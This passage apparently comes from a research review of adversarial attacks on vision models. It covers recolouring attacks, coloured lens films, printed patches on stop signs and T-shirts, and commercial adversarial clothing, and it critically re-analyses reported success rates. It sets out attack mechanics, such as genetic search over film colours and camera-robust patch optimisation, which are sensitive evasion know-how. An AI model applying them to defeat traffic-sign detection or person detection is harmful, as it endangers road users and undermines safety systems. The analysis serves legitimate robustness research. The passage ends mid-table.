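The program tries random shifts in hue and saturation until the label changes, up to 1,000 times per image. It allows any hue from the start but widens the range of saturation shifts slowly, so it tries less garish pictures first. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, the attack cut the accuracy of a VGG16 classifier from 93.6% to 5.7%.

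The first try, a random change of hue alone, fooled the classifier on just over 14% of the images. Most of the attack's success therefore came from trying many colours and keeping one that worked.

Shifting every hue can turn faces green and grass pink. To avoid this, *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) first runs a network that finds people, plants, water and sky. People keep their colours, plants stay between green and yellow, and water and sky stay between green and blue. Everything else can take any colour, and lightness doesn't change anywhere. *ColorFool* also tries random colour changes, starting with small ones, and needs only the classifier's label.

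Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the attack on 3,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. They also tested a version without the colour limits. The table gives success rates for images made to fool ResNet50, a widely used classifier.

| Attack | ResNet50 (%) | ResNet18 (%) | AlexNet (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hue and saturation shift | 88.9 | 54.0 | 76.9 |
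| ColorFool without colour limits | 94.8 | 36.2 | 60.8 |
| ColorFool | 91.7 | 34.8 | 59.2 |

Limiting plants, water, sky and people to plausible colours lowers the attack's success rate by about three points on ResNet50 and less than two on the other networks. The two versions of the attack differ only in these limits, so the drop is a fairly clean estimate of how much a natural look weakens a recolouring attack. The estimate may be too low, since the limits have no effect on photographs that contain none of the four.

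The crude hue shift transferred best, which Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute to its large changes across the whole picture. These changes also produce the strangest colours.

Shamsabadi and colleagues measured image quality with NIMA, a network that predicts how highly people will rate a photograph. It gave ColorFool's images 5.24, the original photographs 5.23 and the hue-shifted ones 4.80. But it also gave 5.24 to the version without limits, whose colours they call unrealistic. A high NIMA score is therefore weak evidence that an image looks natural.

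### Colour curves

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, used the colour curve, a standard photo-editing tool, in their attack. They call it AdvCF, the same abbreviation Hu and Shi use for their coloured-film attack.

A colour curve assigns a new level to every old level of red, green or blue. Zhao and colleagues build it from $K$ straight pieces, and a weight $\theta_k$ sets how steep each piece is. A level $x$ between 0 and 1 that falls in piece $k$ becomes

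$$F(x) = \frac{\theta_1 + \dots + \theta_{k-1} + (Kx-k+1)\,\theta_k}{\theta_1 + \dots + \theta_K}$$

With four pieces and weights in the ratio 1 : 1 : 4 : 2, a level of 0.6 falls in the third piece and becomes (1 + 1 + 0.4 × 4) / 8 = 0.45. Levels 0 and 1 do not change. Every weight is positive, so the curve always rises and keeps the levels in each channel in the same order from dark to light.

The main version has 64 pieces for each of three colours, or 192 weights. The program adjusts these weights by following the gradient of the classifier's output, so this is a white-box attack. The attack fooled the Inception-v3 classifier on 88.7% of 1,000 images. Random search was much weaker, even with ten times as many trials, and adding pieces made the search harder.

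Zhao and colleagues also tested how much ordinary photo filters reduce accuracy, a control missing from most work on colour attacks. A classifier's accuracy was 95.1% on the original images, 86.2% after an Instagram filter called Nashville and 87.8% after one called Toaster. When the program optimised the curves while steering the pictures towards the same two looks, accuracy fell to 8.7% and 8.5%. The control is imperfect because the steering only encourages a resemblance to the filter and the optimised pictures may have more extreme colours.

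In a survey, paid workers saw pairs of adversarial images and chose the one they would rather share on social media. At the settings used, all the attacks had about the same success on unseen models. Workers preferred the colour curves to ColorFool 60.1% of the time, but chose the curves only about a third of the time against two attacks that can change colours locally.

A single tinted film colours the whole scene the same way, so an attacker can't use it to change regions separately. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) raises a similar objection to ColorFool, arguing that recolouring regions separately is easy in an image file but hard on real objects.

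Zhao and colleagues also attacked semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a scene. This task is closer to what a self-driving car does. They measured the overlap between predicted and true regions (IoU). White-box attacks on four networks reduced IoU to between 28% and 45% of its value on the original images.

### How the coloured-film attack works

Hu and Shi's program stores each candidate film as a string of 26 bits, with eight each for the red, green and blue levels and two for the opacity. In their example, the four possible opacities are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so the string 10010111 00011001 01011101 10 means red 151, green 25, blue 93 and opacity 0.5.

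The program tints the photograph with each candidate in software. Hu and Shi refer to a function $S$ that combines film and photograph, but don't print its formula. If it is an ordinary blend, each new level is a weighted average of the photograph and the film. At opacity 0.5, a grass-green pixel with levels 81, 141 and 61 becomes

$$0.5 \times (81,\,141,\,61) + 0.5 \times (151,\,25,\,93) = (116,\,83,\,77)$$

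which is a dull reddish brown. The same film turns a black pixel into a dark purplish red. A clear film that only absorbs light couldn't brighten a black object, so a blend of this kind behaves more like coloured haze than like tinted plastic.

The genetic algorithm starts with random strings. For each one, it tints the photograph, runs the classifier and records the confidence in the correct label, which it tries to lower. After each round, it replaces the tenth of the strings that gave the highest confidence with new random ones. Strings then exchange parts at a crossover rate of 0.7, and some bits flip at a mutation rate of 0.1. Mutation can make small or large changes, since flipping the last bit of the red level changes 151 to 150, while flipping the first changes it to 23.

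The attack is black-box, since it needs only the classifier's confidence scores. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* nevertheless calls it a kind of white-box attack, because it needs the score for the correct label.

The program stops as soon as one film changes the label, and its score does not favour fainter films. Starting at the lowest opacity and raising it only when necessary would better show how visible a successful film has to be.

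### Success rates and opacity

Hu and Shi ran the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet50 had labelled correctly, and it succeeded on 95.9% of them, counting any change of label as a success. In one of their examples, several films made the classifier call a cliff an alp, which is a much smaller mistake than calling a turtle a jellyfish.

They then measured success at seven fixed opacity levels. The bottom row gives the contrast that an ordinary blend would leave in the photograph.

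| Opacity | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success (%) | 15.8 | 27.6 | 38.9 | 54.6 | 69.2 | 82.1 | 92.4 |
| Contrast left (%) | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |

The headline figure of 95.9% is higher than every result in this table, and Hu and Shi don't explain why. One difference is that the main search can use any of four opacities. If these were the 0.3 to 0.6 of the example, the extra options would help only with photographs where a fainter film works and a film of opacity 0.6 does not. Raising the success rate from 82.1% to 95.9% would take about 138 such photographs in 1,000, which seems unlikely because success rises steadily with opacity.

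Two other explanations are more plausible. The main search may have allowed opacities above 0.7, or the search behind the table may have been less thorough. Hu and Shi describe the limits as adjustable and don't give the ones they used for the headline result. The 95.9% is hard to interpret without knowing how strong the films were, so the table is the better guide. At opacity 0.3, where a photograph keeps most of its contrast, the attack failed more often than it succeeded.

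### How much of it is plain colour damage

Hu and Shi also tested films without searching for the best one for each photograph. They took 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and applied 27 films to every one, all at opacity 0.4. The 27 colours are the combinations of red, green and blue at levels 0, 127 and 255. A companion paper, Hu and Shi's *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), gives the full results for six networks. For ResNet50 they include:

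| Film at opacity 0.4 | Accuracy (%) | Correct answers lost (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.83 | – |
| Black | 82.65 | 4 |
| Grey | 81.94 | 5 |
| White | 79.44 | 7 |
| Average of all 27 | 68.5 | 20 |
| Green | 51.72 | 40 |
| Magenta | 49.27 | 43 |

The magenta film cut accuracy by 36.56 points, or about 43% of the answers that had been correct. Searching for a separate film for each photograph at the same opacity gave a success rate of 54.6%. The two tests used different photographs, but the comparison suggests that one harmful colour does most of the damage that the search did at this opacity.

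The search should have gained more than that if different colours fool the classifier on different photographs. Trying all 27 films on each photograph and keeping any that worked would then succeed more often than magenta alone, and the genetic algorithm could choose from 16.8 million colours. In Hosseini and Poovendran's test, repeated tries raised success from 14% to well over 90%. So either the classifier tends to fail on the same photographs under every strong colour, or the search behind the opacity table stopped too early. The second possibility would also help to explain the puzzling headline figure.

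The result for a single fixed film may be more relevant to an attacker, because the film stays on the lens while the scene changes and the attacker can't fit a new one for every frame. A separate search makes more sense when there is one known target, such as a particular road sign.

The grey film helps separate the effect of colour from that of fading. In an ordinary blend, a film of opacity 0.4 removes 40% of the contrast whatever its colour. ResNet50 lost less than four points with the grey film and almost 37 with the magenta one, so most of magenta's damage must come from the tint.

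A second table in the companion paper, which compares ResNet models of different depths, gives ResNet50 the same accuracy without a film, 85.83%, but lower scores under films: 77.31% with grey, 64.14% with white, 45.33% with magenta and 42.97% with yellow. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Grey still lowers accuracy far less than magenta, but a white film could lower it by anything from 6 to 22 points.

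The photographs in Hu and Shi's test may also have been too easy, because at least some of them probably came from the images on which the networks had trained. AlexNet classified 71.59% of the untouched photographs correctly in that test but 51.7% in the ColorFool test, which used ImageNet photographs kept apart from training. ResNet50 classified only 72.6% correctly in the ColorFool test. If Hu and Shi did use training images, accuracy on new photographs would be lower, with or without a film.

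A tint misleads a classifier partly because some classes usually appear with certain colours. Hu and Shi cite a 2021 paper by De and Pedersen for the link between jellyfish and blue backgrounds. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes similar cases in an attack that recolours photographs with a neural network. When the target label was "golf cart", the attack tinted the whole picture green, and golf carts usually appear on grass. When the target label for a picture of a car was "tench", a kind of fish, the tint was blue. These few striking examples do not show how often the explanation holds.

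Hu and Shi suggest that green films do so much damage because the training set contains many green pictures. That can't be the whole explanation, since magenta, which contains no green, did slightly more damage to ResNet50.

### Transfer to other classifiers

Hu and Shi tested the tinted images that had fooled ResNet50 on seven other classifiers. Success rates ranged from 26.05% on Inception-v3 to 96.44% on AlexNet. The results for the plain magenta film suggest that some networks perform badly under any strong tint. This is a simpler explanation for such results than Hu and Shi's, which is that the attack transfers well. The table compares the five networks that appear in both tests.

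| Network | Fooled by films found on ResNet50 (%) | Errors under the magenta film (%) | Errors with no film (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 96.4 | 87.9 | 28.4 |
| MobileNet | 67.9 | 55.6 | 19.3 |
| VGG19 | 60.5 | 51.0 | 17.5 |
| DenseNet | 36.0 | 37.1 | 17.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 28.6 | 32.7 | 24.1 |

The order is the same in the first two columns, and the magenta film caused more errors on DenseNet and GoogLeNet than the transferred films did. The transferred films were tested on easier images, all of which ResNet50 had recognised without a film. Even so, an attacker who knows nothing about the target might do about as well with a sheet of magenta plastic as with a film optimised on ResNet50.

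Hu and Shi don't report whether the other networks had labelled the untinted photographs correctly. Some of AlexNet's errors would have happened without any film. The problem is more serious for GoogLeNet, because its transfer rate of 28.6% is close to its 24.1% error rate on ordinary photographs. That error rate is probably lower on the photographs that ResNet50 recognised, but there is still little sign that the films transferred to GoogLeNet.

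Zhao and colleagues' colour curves fooled networks in a similar order. Curves optimised on ResNet50 fooled AlexNet on 71.0% of the images, VGG19 on 34.7%, DenseNet on 33.1% and Inception-v3 on 17.2%. The researchers suspect that Inception-v3's elaborate design makes it harder to fool, though differences in training could also be responsible.

### Colour casts and current models

All of these classifiers date from 2012 to 2018. Recent tests of colour mostly use vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. In *ColorBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 of these models on 493 photographs, using multiple-choice questions whose answers don't depend on colour. They made nine recoloured versions of each photograph by rotating the hue by 90, 180 or 270 degrees in the whole image, in the object the question was about, or in the largest unrelated region.

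A photograph counted as a pass only if the model answered correctly for the original and all nine versions. The pass rate ranged from 38.7% for the smallest model to 86.2% for InternVL2.5-78B, one of the largest. It was 46.2% for GPT-4o and 70.7% for Gemini 2 Flash. When Liang and colleagues had the models reason step by step before answering, these two rates rose to 69.9% and 73.6%.

Under this strict rule, a model that answered each version correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass on only about 60% of the photographs. A model can also fail because it gets the original wrong, so a low score isn't necessarily due to colour. The results show that model size and reasoning help, but they can't be converted into an attack success rate.

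*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested vision-language models on many kinds of image damage. Its main finding was that they are highly sensitive to spatial changes and to resampling, which changes the grid of pixels. Colour may therefore not be their main weakness.

The newest of these tests, *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (October 2026), tests colour casts directly by asking eight models to judge the colour of the light in a scene. The answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the true value, while the other five models gave answers close to ordinary daylight whatever the light was.

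A model could detect a colour cast and still fail to correct for it. Claude Opus 4.7 named the direction of the cast correctly every time, but picked the correctly balanced version of an image only two-thirds of the time. Another task tested whether models kept the same name for a patch of colour as the light changed. Seven of the eight models tied at 73.3%, counting only patches that the model had named correctly in standard daylight, and the three that judged the light best had no advantage.

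A model could be bad at naming colours and still be good at recognising turtles. ColorBench is closer to the coloured-film attack because its questions aren't about colour, but it shifts an image's hues instead of applying one tint to the whole image, and it doesn't search for the most harmful colour.

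## Printed patches and garments in front of real cameras

Few researchers have measured how well a printed naturalistic patch works. Their results range from a T-shirt that hid its wearer in most frames of a video to stop-sign patches that did no better than a plain square once the camera was 45 cm away.

### What changes between the file and the camera

In a physical attack, a printer turns a file into an object, and a camera turns the scene back into a file. Wei, Wang and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024) that earlier work dealt with the printing step and overlooked the camera step.

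Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, and Hu and colleagues' GAN method has no non-printability score to account for this. A picture of a dog contains mostly ordinary colours, so it may print more accurately than garish static, but none of the trials described here tested this.

Cloth also creases and stretches, which attackers can simulate during training. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes a further remedy, a tile that repeats across the whole garment. Training uses random crops of the repeated pattern, so that whichever part faces the camera can still work. A single picture on the chest is hidden when the wearer turns around or folds their arms.

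A printed patch loses detail as it gets farther from the camera. If a camera has a 60-degree field of view and its software shrinks each frame to 416 pixels across, a print 30 cm wide covers about 54 pixels at 2 m and 11 pixels at 10 m. BigGAN's pictures are 128 pixels wide, so most of their detail never reaches the detector. If the wearer turns 60 degrees away from the camera, the visible width halves.

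*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) measured how distance affected the detection of cut-out figures of people, with and without patches. Trained patches generally had less effect as the camera moved away, but the detector also became less confident about figures with no patch. A detector may therefore miss a distant wearer because of the distance rather than the patch, so a trial needs a no-patch control at every distance. The paper attributes its erratic results partly to ambient light and losses in the imaging process.

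Lighting and the object's own colour can greatly affect how well a printed patch works. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), researchers put printed patches on a grey, a white and a blue car and filmed them from the air. They divided the detector's objectness score with the patch by its score without one, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. In a car park, the ratio ranged from 0.208 to 0.746, depending on the car and the lighting. The patch arrangement that worked best in digital tests did not work best in print.

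Finally, the camera processes what its sensor records, filling in missing colour values, removing noise, correcting for the colour of the light and adjusting contrast. Noise removal can blur the fine detail that a patch depends on, and colour correction can shift its hues. Each manufacturer processes images differently, so the same shirt can look different in images from two cameras side by side.

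### A T-shirt two metres from the camera

Hu and colleagues printed their GAN patch, which they had trained on YOLOv4tiny, on a T-shirt at 40 × 30 cm. They filmed the wearer beside a second person in an ordinary shirt, about two metres from the camera. Both people took a step back and forth and from side to side. The researchers ran YOLOv4tiny on the video and measured recall, the share of a person's appearances that the detector found.

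| Setting | Ordinary shirt (%) | Shirt with the patch (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab | 100 | 23.80 |
| Living room | 100 | 24.49 |
| Hallway | 100 | 38.46 |
| Balcony | 100 | 44.33 |
| Grass | 100 | 43.14 |

The detector missed the wearer between 56% and 76% of the time, which is good evidence that a naturalistic patch can still work when printed on cloth. Hu and colleagues quote the lowest indoor and outdoor recall in their text. Simple average recall is about 29% indoors and 44% outdoors. They describe the outdoor settings as much more challenging, but the trial doesn't establish whether the light, the background or something else made the difference.

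The conditions favoured the attack, because the wearer stood close to the camera and the patch had been trained against the same detector. The only control was an ordinary shirt, so the trial didn't test how well an unoptimised picture of the same size would have done. As a rough comparison, a grey patch hid 30% of people from YOLOv4-tiny in digital tests by Wang and colleagues, so the optimised picture probably did much more than cover part of the body. Hu and colleagues also didn't print a noise patch, so their trial doesn't measure how much the natural look weakened the attack.

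Even with a recall of 24%, a detector would probably find the wearer quickly if a single detection is enough. If its misses were independent from frame to frame, the wearer would have only about a 7% chance of going undetected for ten frames, or 0.4 seconds of video at 25 frames a second. The true chance is higher because neighbouring frames look alike, so misses tend to come in runs.

### Printed tests of later naturalistic patches

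Papers on later methods have mostly shown pictures of successful attacks without reporting success rates. Lapid and colleagues tested their black-box GAN patch only digitally and left real-world trials to future work. Their query-based attack would be harder to carry out with printed patches, because the attacker would have to either print thousands of candidates or search in software and hope that the result still worked when printed.

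For DiffPatch, Wang and colleagues designed nine T-shirts and photographed them with the help of 20 participants in places such as a laboratory, a cafeteria, a subway station and a shopping mall. The collection, AdvT-shirt-1K, contains 1,131 photographs of individuals and groups, some with more than ten people. The researchers marked the position of every person and patch so that others can use the photographs to develop defences.

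This is a much wider range of scenes than in Hu and colleagues' trial, but Wang and colleagues report the attack's success only in a graph of how well YOLOv5s detected people at different confidence thresholds. They conclude that the shirts were effective. The threshold matters because an operator worried about such shirts could lower it and accept more false alarms. The collection took six months, during which they refined their method several times, so the nine shirts may not all represent its final version.

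For Diff-NAT, Yan and colleagues printed patches on 40 × 40 cm carriers, a third larger in area than Hu and colleagues' print, and attached them to volunteers. In their example pictures for four YOLO detectors, the Diff-NAT patches hide people or lower the detector's confidence, while the GAN patch and DM-NAP mostly fail. Yan and colleagues give no success rate and don't say how many photographs they took, so the pictures show that a printed Diff-NAT patch can work but are weak evidence that it works more often than the other two. The GAN patch's failure in one photograph is consistent with Hu and colleagues' trial, in which the detector also found the wearer in many frames.

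*AdvSerial* compared printed attacks by measuring how often a detector found people moving in six different ways. The detector found everyone who wore no patch. The next table compares NatPatch, a natural-looking patch, with AdvTexture, a garish repeating pattern for clothing.

| Movement | NatPatch, people found (%) | AdvTexture, people found (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing | 75 | 8 |
| Turning | 79 | 22 |
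| Swinging arms | 89 | 61 |
| Walking | 85 | 53 |
| Running | 83 | 49 |
| Sneaking | 73 | 17 |

The natural-looking patch hid its wearer at most 27% of the time, and the garish pattern did better in every row. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a natural look, because AdvTexture can cover a whole garment and NatPatch may have trained under easier conditions. The effect of movement is clearer, since the same garish pattern hid a standing person 92% of the time and a walking one only 47%. Hu and colleagues' participants took only single steps, so their results may not apply to someone walking down a street.

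Small samples are another problem. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* tested 24 × 24 cm prints at several distances and angles, with 20 trials for each combination. If 10 of 20 trials succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Twenty trials are enough to find the distance at which a patch stops working, but too few to rank patches of similar strength.

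### The same patch in front of six cameras

Wei and colleagues used two conventional cameras (a Sony and a Canon) and four phones to photograph the same scene, in which one person carried a printed patch and another did not. The detector's confidence in the person with the patch varied considerably from camera to camera, while its confidence in the other person barely changed.

Their attack, called CAP, builds this variation into the training. Wei and colleagues first trained a neural network to imitate a camera's processing, using 2,270 pairs of images from before and after processing. The network takes six settings, which control colour, tone and noise removal. The attack then alternates between two searches. For 20 steps, the program changes the patch $P$ to increase the detector's error $L$. For the next 20, it keeps the patch fixed and changes the camera settings $\Theta$ to reduce that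 error. In simplified form, the aim is

$$\max_P \; \min_\Theta \; L\big(g(I \oplus f(P;\Theta)),\, y\big)$$

where $f$ is the imitation camera, $\oplus$ pastes the processed patch into photograph $I$, $g$ is the detector and $y$ is the correct answer. The patch therefore has to work under the camera settings that suit it least.

In the printed test, each camera took five photographs in each of four sessions, giving 20 per camera and 120 per patch. The table gives the attack success rate on YOLOv5. T-SEA is the noise method designed for transfer between detectors.

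| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 noise patch | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 17.5 |
| T-SEA | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| CAP without the imitation camera | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 | 70.0 |
| CAP with random camera settings | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 68.3 |
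| CAP | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 | 95.8 |

The 2019 patch succeeded in 7 of 20 photographs on the Canon and in none on the iPhone, so a test with only one camera could have led to a very different conclusion depending on the camera. Smaller differences mean little, since 10 percentage points is only two photographs.

The middle rows show that training against the least favourable camera settings made CAP more reliable, with a gain of about 26 points. Choosing settings at random during training, much as Expectation over Transformation does for rotation and scale, gave no improvement over ignoring the camera. Wei and colleagues describe the random version as better than the one that ignores the camera, but its average is slightly lower and it varies just as much between cameras. CAP was already far ahead of the 2019 patch without any imitation camera, so most of its lead over that patch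 must have another cause.

Average precision (AP) can be misleading, as T-SEA's results show. In the digital test without simulated camera processing, T-SEA lowered AP to 21.2, a stronger result than CAP's 37.7, but when printed it almost never hid anyone. It tended to make the detector draw several boxes on one person, and the extra false boxes lowered AP. In the printed test, Wei and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if any box remained on the person, even one covering only half the body.

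They didn't print any naturalistic patches, because those methods also aim for stealth and had done poorly in the digital test. In that test, Hu and colleagues' GAN patch hid 7.4% of people without simulated processing and 8.8% to 16.9% under four camera settings. Random noise hid 7.3% without processing and 8.5% to 14.9% under the same settings, so the GAN patch did little more than cover part of the body.

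That result is much worse than others have reported. In Wang and colleagues' digital tests, a GAN patch trained on YOLOv4-tiny hid 41.4% of people from YOLOv5s, compared with 15.5% for a grey patch. Wei and colleagues had trained their YOLOv5 further on the INRIA photographs, which may have made it harder to fool with a patch trained on another detector. Their finding is good evidence that an old naturalistic patch can fail completely on a new detector, but it doesn't show that a naturalistic patch trained on the detector it attacks would fail in print.

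In digital tests by Wei and colleagues, camera processing raised the attack success rate in 35 of 36 combinations of nine kinds of patch and four camera settings, including all four for random noise. These results don't support their claim that camera processing naturally weakens attacks. Whether processing strengthens or weakens a patch seems to depend on the settings.

### Naturalistic patches on a stop sign

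The most carefully controlled test of printed naturalistic patches involves road signs. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D’Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) used a Quanser QCar, a small self-driving research car with a camera and an onboard computer.

They first trained the detector for this camera. They cut signs out of a German collection of traffic-sign photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds that the car had recorded, matching the brightness and reproducing the lens distortion. They then used Hu and colleagues' GAN method to make patches from pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear. They trained the patches on YOLOv5m, a medium-sized detector, while the car ran the smaller YOLOv5n. Both detectors were trained on the same images, so the attacker knew a good deal about the target.

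D'Urso and colleagues mounted each patch on a stop sign in three positions, at three sizes and at five distances from the car. They did the same with plain white and black squares, for 225 combinations in total. The car and sign stayed still while the detector ran for 15 seconds, and the researchers recorded its average confidence that the object was a stop sign.

The table shows the change in confidence, averaged over the three positions. "Plain" is the mean of the white and black squares, and "natural" is the mean of the three generated pictures.

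| Distance (m) | Confidence with no patch | Small plain | Small natural | Medium plain | Medium natural | Large plain | Large natural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.78 | +0.01 | −0.18 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| 0.38 | 0.71 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| 0.45 | 0.85 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
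| 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The large natural patches caused the biggest drop in confidence, 0.35 at the closest distance, but plain squares of the same size caused a drop of 0.25, so about 70% of the effect came from covering part of the sign. The small patches at the same distance are better evidence that the optimisation worked, because they lowered confidence by 0.18 while plain squares of the same size had no effect.

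At distances of 0.45 m or more, the generated pictures did no better on average than the plain squares. In 8 of their 45 results, the detector's confidence was slightly higher than with no patch. Most of these increases are probably noise, because confidence in the bare sign varied between 0.71 and 0.90 with no steady relation to distance.

D'Urso and colleagues attribute the fading effect to the number of pixels a patch occupies. At 0.30 m, the large patch covered 14.2% of the whole image and the small one 6.3%. Apparent area falls with the square of distance, so at 0.45 m the large patch should also have covered about 6.3%. But at that distance the large pictures had no advantage over plain squares, while the small ones at 0.30 m had an advantage of nearly 0.19. Pixel count therefore can't be the whole explanation. The size of the sign in the image probably matters too, and at 0.30 m the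 camera is unusually close to it.

The results suggest that these patches pose little danger. The lowest average confidence in the study was about 0.40, although D'Urso and colleagues don't report how often the detector missed the sign entirely. A car approaching from a distance would also detect the sign before it came close enough for the patch to work. Whether it would still stop depends on whether its software retains the earlier detection. The researchers plan to test this by letting the detector control the brakes.

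Their averages hide differences between the three positions, and an attacker would choose the most effective one. They also didn't test a noise patch, so their results don't show whether the natural look caused the weak effect. But they used plain squares as a control, which Hu and colleagues' T-shirt trial lacked, and this control changed the interpretation of nearly every result.

### Garments on sale in 2026

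Makers of adversarial clothing rarely try to make it inconspicuous. In 2026, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert released Digital Camouflage, a button-down shirt with blurry patches of green and pink. He made it in response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy Berlin square and subway station. The cameras' software classifies the behaviour of passers-by as normal or suspicious.

In *Digital Camouflage*, Weckert (2026) says he trained the pattern himself with open-source software from *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, a 2022 paper by a different Hu and colleagues. The method produces a repeating tile for covering a whole garment. Coverage is important to the method. When Wei and colleagues tested it digitally as a single small patch, it hid only 8.8% of people, about the same as random noise.

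Weckert developed and tested the shirt on YOLO. He reports that the detector stops registering the wearer as a person, but gives no success rate, and he warns that results depend on the model, distance, angle and light. The journalist Jason Koebler describes a demonstration in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (404 Media, 2026). He writes that a green box marked "person" disappeared from a video screen when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away. He repeated this with the same result.

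Koebler's account is independent evidence that the shirt can work, but the conditions were easy. He held the shirt up, which kept the pattern facing the camera, and the artist had set up the camera. He doesn't mention trying an ordinary floral shirt, which would have been a useful control.

Cap_able, an Italian company that Rachele Didero co-founded, sells knitted trousers, hoodies and dresses with adversarial patterns. According to Dezeen's *Cap_able blocks facial recognition software with knitted clothing*, the company tested its Manifesto Collection on YOLO, which missed the wearers or labelled them as dogs, zebras or giraffes. In The Record's *Facial recognition's latest foe*, Didero put the success rate at around 60%.

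The 60% figure comes from the company's own tests. Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* reports that Cap_able's team of six carries them out. None of these accounts names the version of YOLO or explains whether the figure is a percentage of frames, photographs or people, so it can't be compared with Hu and colleagues' recall or with the success rates for CAP.

These makers use YOLO only to decide whether an image contains a person, although press reports often describe such clothes as protection against facial recognition. Facial recognition compares a face with stored ones, and a patterned sweater leaves the face uncovered. The sweater might still prevent recognition if a system looks for faces only inside the boxes drawn by a person detector, but it would probably make no difference if the system searches the whole image.

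### Protest and concealment

The designers openly want their clothes to attract attention. In Domus' *A fashion brand wants to make you invisible to AI surveillance systems* (2026), Didero says the clothes are "not designed to be neutral" and should provoke a reaction. Politecnico di Milano, the university that supported the project, says Cap_able's main goal is to raise awareness of privacy. Weckert calls his shirt a visible signal that not everyone consents to being read by machines, and says it is neither a tool for evading the police nor a promise of anonymity. Nicole Scheller, co-founder of the brand Urban Privacy, says in The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* that such clothes raise awareness because they are so eye-catching.

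For customers who share these aims, a shirt that looked like ordinary clothing would defeat part of the purpose. Judging by the market, some wearers seem to value protest more than stealth, although the designers' statements are only indirect evidence of what buyers want. Cap_able also promises protection, and its co-founder told STIRworld that customers buy both a message and a way to opt out.

The loud patterns may also have a technical reason. STIRworld reports that adversarial images work best with as many colours as possible. A designer who can't make a quiet pattern strong enough may find it convenient to present a loud one as a statement. The garments therefore don't show that stealth is unimportant to people who need to avoid a camera, and they may have little use for a shirt that passers-by will remember.

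### What demonstrations can't show about deployed surveillance

Simon Weckert photographed and filmed his Digital Camouflage shirt at Kottbusser Tor, but his demonstrations use a generic YOLO detector, not the police system. He says the authorities are keeping the system's manufacturer secret and nobody outside can test how the system reacts. Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* says the shirt "cannot be detected using AI video systems", a claim Weckert himself does not make.

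The pattern may therefore not affect the detector. In the digital tests, patches often lost much of their strength on an unfamiliar model, and in the six-camera study, an unfamiliar camera could have a similar effect. An operator can also replace the software after the shirt has gone on sale, or train it on photographs of people wearing the shirt.

Deployed systems also have more chances to detect a person than systems in a demonstration. They record continuously, and tracking software can follow someone through a few missed frames. Street cameras are usually mounted high and film people walking, turning and passing behind one another. A wearer may pass several cameras and has to evade all of them to stay undetected. Even if the detector missed the person completely, an officer could still see them in the video.

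None of this proves that the garments would fail at Kottbusser Tor. In a useful test, the same people would walk the same route in the adversarial shirt and in an equally loud ordinary one. Testers would record them with cameras at street height and run several current detectors on the footage with tracking switched on. The police could run this test on their own system. Outsiders could test only substitutes, which would show whether the pattern works on a range of detectors but not whether it works on the one the police use.

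## Films, stickers and coloured light in front of real cameras

A film over the lens covers the whole picture however the objects move, so folds, turns and distance do not weaken its effect as they do that of a printed shirt. In Hu and Shi's trials with a real camera, coloured films fooled a classifier in 78% to 87% of the photographs. Hu and Shi report no trial with a clear film, so it is unclear how much of this the colour caused.

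### The coloured-film trials

Hu and Shi used software to find a film, printed it and took photographs through it with an iPhone 6s. They counted any wrong label from the ResNet50 classifier as a success. The indoor objects included a cleaver, a plastic bag and a street sign. Outdoors they photographed a black swan, a rubbish bin and a street sign, as well as a stop sign from three angles.

The number of stop-sign photographs isn't reported, but the percentages fit 27 at each angle. The last column shows the 95% confidence interval for each result, which is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with it.

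| Trial | Successes | Success rate (%) | Plausible range (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indoors | 21 of 26 | 80.77 | 61–93 |
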